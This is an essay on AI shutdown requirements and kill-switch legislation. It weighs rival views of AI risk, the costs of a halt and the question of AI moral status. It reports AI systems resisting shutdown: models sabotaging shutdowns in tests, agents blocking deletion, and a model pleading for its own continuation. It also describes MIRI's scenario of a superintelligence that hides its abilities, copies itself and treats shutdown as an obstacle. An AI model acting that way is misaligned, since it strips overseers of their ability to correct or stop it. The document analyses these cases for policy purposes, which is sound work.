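The hardened switch is worthwhile in every case, so its supporters don't need to agree about how likely resistance is. If developers do become less careful, it is also a better choice than the ordinary switch once the chance of resistance exceeds about 17 per cent. The argument from uncertainty is therefore stronger for a requirement that includes attempts to defeat the switch than for one that a developer can meet with an ordinary drill. A law could also reduce false confidence by making developers publish how often the switch failed in those attempts.

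### The view that AI is normal technology

Although Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, their 2025 essay lists fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it automatically at a set threshold, among the ordinary ways of controlling AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary of their view, oliviahelens writes that they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's jobs. People with that job would need a way to stop the systems they control.

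Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that make sense only if superintelligence is coming. They argue that limiting who may build or publish powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and make society less resilient. If AI is a normal technology, such limits would do harm without a compensating benefit. Their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

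This is a good reason to check each policy under both views instead of assuming that caution is harmless. A halting requirement passes this check if it covers only the copies a developer controls, because it then does not stop anyone from building or publishing a model. The final text of SB 1047 was limited in this way, but the bill's February draft seemed to cover every copy and would have failed the check.

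A more damaging objection on the tool picture is that the requirement may add little. The figure of 17.8 compares a switch with no switch, but a company that hosts a model can already turn off its servers. Suppose that, without any law, developers would successfully halt a faulty model 80 per cent of the time. The requirement then improves the success rate by only 19 percentage points, and its net benefit is 0.2 × 100 × 0.19 − 2 = 1.8. If they would succeed more than 89 per cent of the time anyway, it isn't worth its cost. (A developer that was already so well prepared would presumably also pay less than 2 to comply.)

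The example also assumes that someone uses the switch. If staff pressed it on only half the occasions when they should, the benefit with a tool would fall from 17.8 to 7.9. The incidents Perez studied suggest this is a real problem, since the technical means of stopping a harmful system usually existed and nobody used them. A halting requirement therefore does help with tools, but most of the help may come from a duty to halt and from practice rather than from the switch itself.

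### Systems far more capable than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an off switch would be useless against a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at everything that matters. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that such a system would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. One reason they doubt people could stop it, according to The Spectator, is that it could copy itself everywhere.

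According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the system would treat a shutdown as an obstacle to its goal, as the chess program Stockfish treats a blocked line of attack. It would also hide its abilities until nobody could stop it, perhaps because it had become undetectable or indispensable. An indispensable system would not need to tamper with its off switch, because people would be too afraid to use it.

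In the example, a switch that never works against a resisting system adds a loss of only 2, and it would still help with tools and less capable agents. But if developers also become less careful because of the switch, the loss rises to 26, and the requirement is worthwhile only if the chance of facing such a system is below about 40 per cent. Anyone who rejects the requirement on the grounds that a switch can't stop a superintelligence must therefore also believe that people would rely on the switch.

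Soares seems to accept that a switch could help at an earlier stage. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), the host suggests that the police and intelligence services could deal with an escaped AI as they would a criminal gang. Soares grants that people might recover from some early losses of control, but holds that recovery becomes impossible at some point between today's systems and a superintelligence.

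He also doubts that they would act competently before then. About ten years ago, he recalls, people assured him that nobody would connect a powerful AI to the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it. Companies then put their systems online as soon as they could. His example is a good reason not to rely on precautions that are only planned. It also supports legal requirements, since no law obliged the companies to use gatekeepers.

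A critical review of the book in Lawfare finds its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for a halting requirement. If developers first build a series of agents that resist shutdown clumsily and often fail, there will be many occasions when a good switch works. If the first system that resists seriously is already far beyond human control, there may be none. The models that sabotaged shutdowns in tests are some evidence for the first possibility, because they did so inconsistently and researchers could see them doing it.

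### The off switch that MIRI wants

Despite its pessimism about stopping a superintelligence, MIRI calls an "off switch" the international community's top immediate priority. MIRI uses the term for something much broader than a developer's ability to stop its own model. Governments would track specialised AI chips, restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. They could then close individual projects or ban frontier development altogether.

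MIRI's Malo Bourgon told members of Canada's parliament that building an off switch would not itself mean shutting down AI development, but would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to impose strict limits if they ever had the political will (testimony published by openparliament.ca). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, makes the argument from uncertainty almost explicitly. It says that building this capacity does not require everyone to agree about the risks, and that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should support it too, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

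MIRI describes two lesser emergencies in which an off switch would be useful. In one, bots spread false information during a public health crisis. In the other, AI systems get stuck in loops with each other and generate so much traffic that the internet slows down. Neither emergency requires a system with goals. Without preparation, MIRI expects delays, disputes over jurisdiction and needless damage in both cases.

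A law like SB 1047 would supply only a small part of this. Barnett and Scher treat a rapid response to a rogue system as one component of the off switch, and they consider that component insufficient without the ability to sustain a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. According to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, an off switch can prevent extinction only if it reaches far enough and people use it in time. A national halting requirement does not reach foreign developers, and without a duty to halt, it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the switch. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger can still favour such a law as a first step, but has good reason to object if politicians present it as a solution.

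### A joint statement from the two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor have published a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a workshop in July 2025. It doesn't mention shutdown, but several of the points on which all five agree bear on it:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
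- They should develop ways of controlling AI that work even if nobody has solved the problem of alignment.
- Current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Independent auditors should regularly assess the most advanced systems, both during training and at the end of it.

A shutdown mechanism that does not depend on the model's cooperation fits the second point well, and the third point would make a halt less disruptive. It therefore seems that both camps could support a halting requirement for today's models, though neither has endorsed one in this statement.

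They disagree about how long such controls will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also disputes that control without alignment is enough. In the example, the two camps might accept similar success rates for the switch today but very different ones for later systems.

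The statement also expected AI to function mostly as a tool until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well. It predicted that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before then. That prediction now looks wrong, because OpenAI's agents worked together for days in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers should therefore not count on a long period in which nothing tests their shutdown mechanisms.

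### Whether a halt could harm the system

So far, the calculation has included only harm to people. If an AI system had moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake, stopping it might also harm the system. Whether a system has moral status is a separate question from whether it pursues goals. A chess program pursues a goal, but hardly anybody thinks that switching it off wrongs it. Nor does a system's resistance to or acceptance of a shutdown show whether it can suffer.

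If a system did have interests, a halt might harm it by causing distress, frustrating its aims or depriving it of a future worth having. Keeping the weights would do nothing about the distress, and would make the frustration temporary only if someone later let the system resume. Keeping them makes the most difference to the loss of a future. Since a language model has no memory between prompts, its weights and the harness's records together contain almost everything needed to continue where it left off. A halt that preserves both is therefore closer to a general anaesthetic than to death. But a patient who never wakes up has lost as much as one who dies, so preserving the weights and records protects the system very little if nobody ever runs it again.

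It is also unclear whether the interests would belong to the model's weights or to each separate run of the model. If they belong to each run, then saving the weights alone would not preserve the individual that was stopped. But ordinary use, such as closing a chat window, already ends enormous numbers of runs every day, so a halt would pose no special moral problem.

Neither SB 1047 nor the federal AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to destroy a model, and the federal bill would require a company to keep the weights after an emergency order. Both are compatible with preserving models, the main precaution justified by moral uncertainty.

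Anthropic has adopted that precaution voluntarily. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its stated reasons was safety, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The *SurvAIval* tests give this reasoning some support, since agents facing a restricted mode blocked the change half as often as those facing deletion. Storage is cheap, and the commitment does not limit when Anthropic may stop a model. The main drawback is that somebody could steal the stored weights.

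Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is more worried about rights than about preservation. He told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments and rights might prevent people from shutting them down. He is correct about a right not to be stopped, which would be incompatible with any halting requirement, but other protections would still allow halting. A rule against cruelty to AI systems, for example, would not stop an operator from halting one. Even full moral status would not rule out a halt, since governments may quarantine or detain people who endanger others. It would rule out stopping a system carelessly, on poor evidence, or for longer than the danger lasts.

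Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would campaign for its rights whether or not it was conscious. According to TechSpot, he has also argued that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. This has some support from the experiment in which training a model on first-person arguments for continuing made it plead for its own continuation. This concern is a good reason for developers to be careful about what they teach a model about itself, but not a reason to delete old weights or to stop researchers from investigating whether models have interests.

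Dawn reports that a declaration linked to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Personhood would affect a halting requirement mainly if it allowed someone to go to court on a system's behalf and delay an emergency order. A legislature could prevent that delay without settling the rest of an AI system's legal status.

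The original example gives some idea of how much harm to the system would outweigh the benefit of the requirement. A halt of a resisting system succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the requirement has a net benefit of 8, so each successful halt would have to harm the system by more than 80, when the harm it averts is 100. If there were also three needless halts for every necessary one, and they succeeded equally often, the threshold would fall to 20. It could be even lower per copy if a model ran as thousands of copies and each counted separately. Moral status would therefore be a reason to seek better evidence and restart systems sooner well before it was a reason to give up the ability to halt them. Having that ability does not in itself harm a system, unless being permanently in someone else's power is a wrong, as many people would say it is for a human being.

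### What a requirement might displace

A halting requirement could be worthwhile and still take the place of something better. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*), so if it passes one AI bill, it may not pass another for some time.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate it later. They reason that AI may bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that competent institutions take years to build. They think even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is worth funding if it might improve the outcome, but they are much stricter about measures that would slow innovation. The preparations they recommend include reporting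 and transparency rules, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, security for weights, and better pay for government experts.

The list does not include a kill switch, though the ability to halt a model is a clear example of an option that somebody may need later. It requires no prediction about what AI will become, and it costs a company that hosts its own model relatively little. It also depends on several of the listed measures. Officials need reports to learn of an emergency, auditors need to check the switch, and weights need to be secure because the switch cannot stop a stolen copy. A halting requirement that displaced those measures would not be worthwhile on either view of AI.

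Whether governments should have the power to order a halt is a separate question. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because governments might abuse them. Their example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. They concede that one would want officials to have the same kinds of powers in a real emergency. Two months later, the government's order against Fable 5 provided a second example of this difficulty. A legislature that shares their concern could first require companies to have a tested shutdown switch, and debate separately who else may order its use.

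They also criticise SB 1047's definition of the models it covered. They argue that its threshold of $100 million in training costs would have been more or less obsolete within months, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run, not counting earlier experiments. They would let an agency update such definitions, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. This matters for a halting requirement on both views, since a cheap model can malfunction or resist too.

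Officials may also be able to get part of the benefit without taking up legislative time. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss cybersecurity requirements for companies that sell to the government, modelled on a certification programme for defence contractors. Officials could add a tested shutdown switch to these requirements. This would bind only companies that want government contracts, but it would give auditors some practice and produce evidence about what a good switch costs.

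Waiting for that evidence before doing anything would make a halt harder to carry out. MIRI expects shutting down the leading AI services to become steadily more expensive and difficult as AI becomes more entangled with the world economy. A hospital or bank can design its operations around a possible halt far more easily before it depends on a model than afterwards, whatever the reason for the halt.
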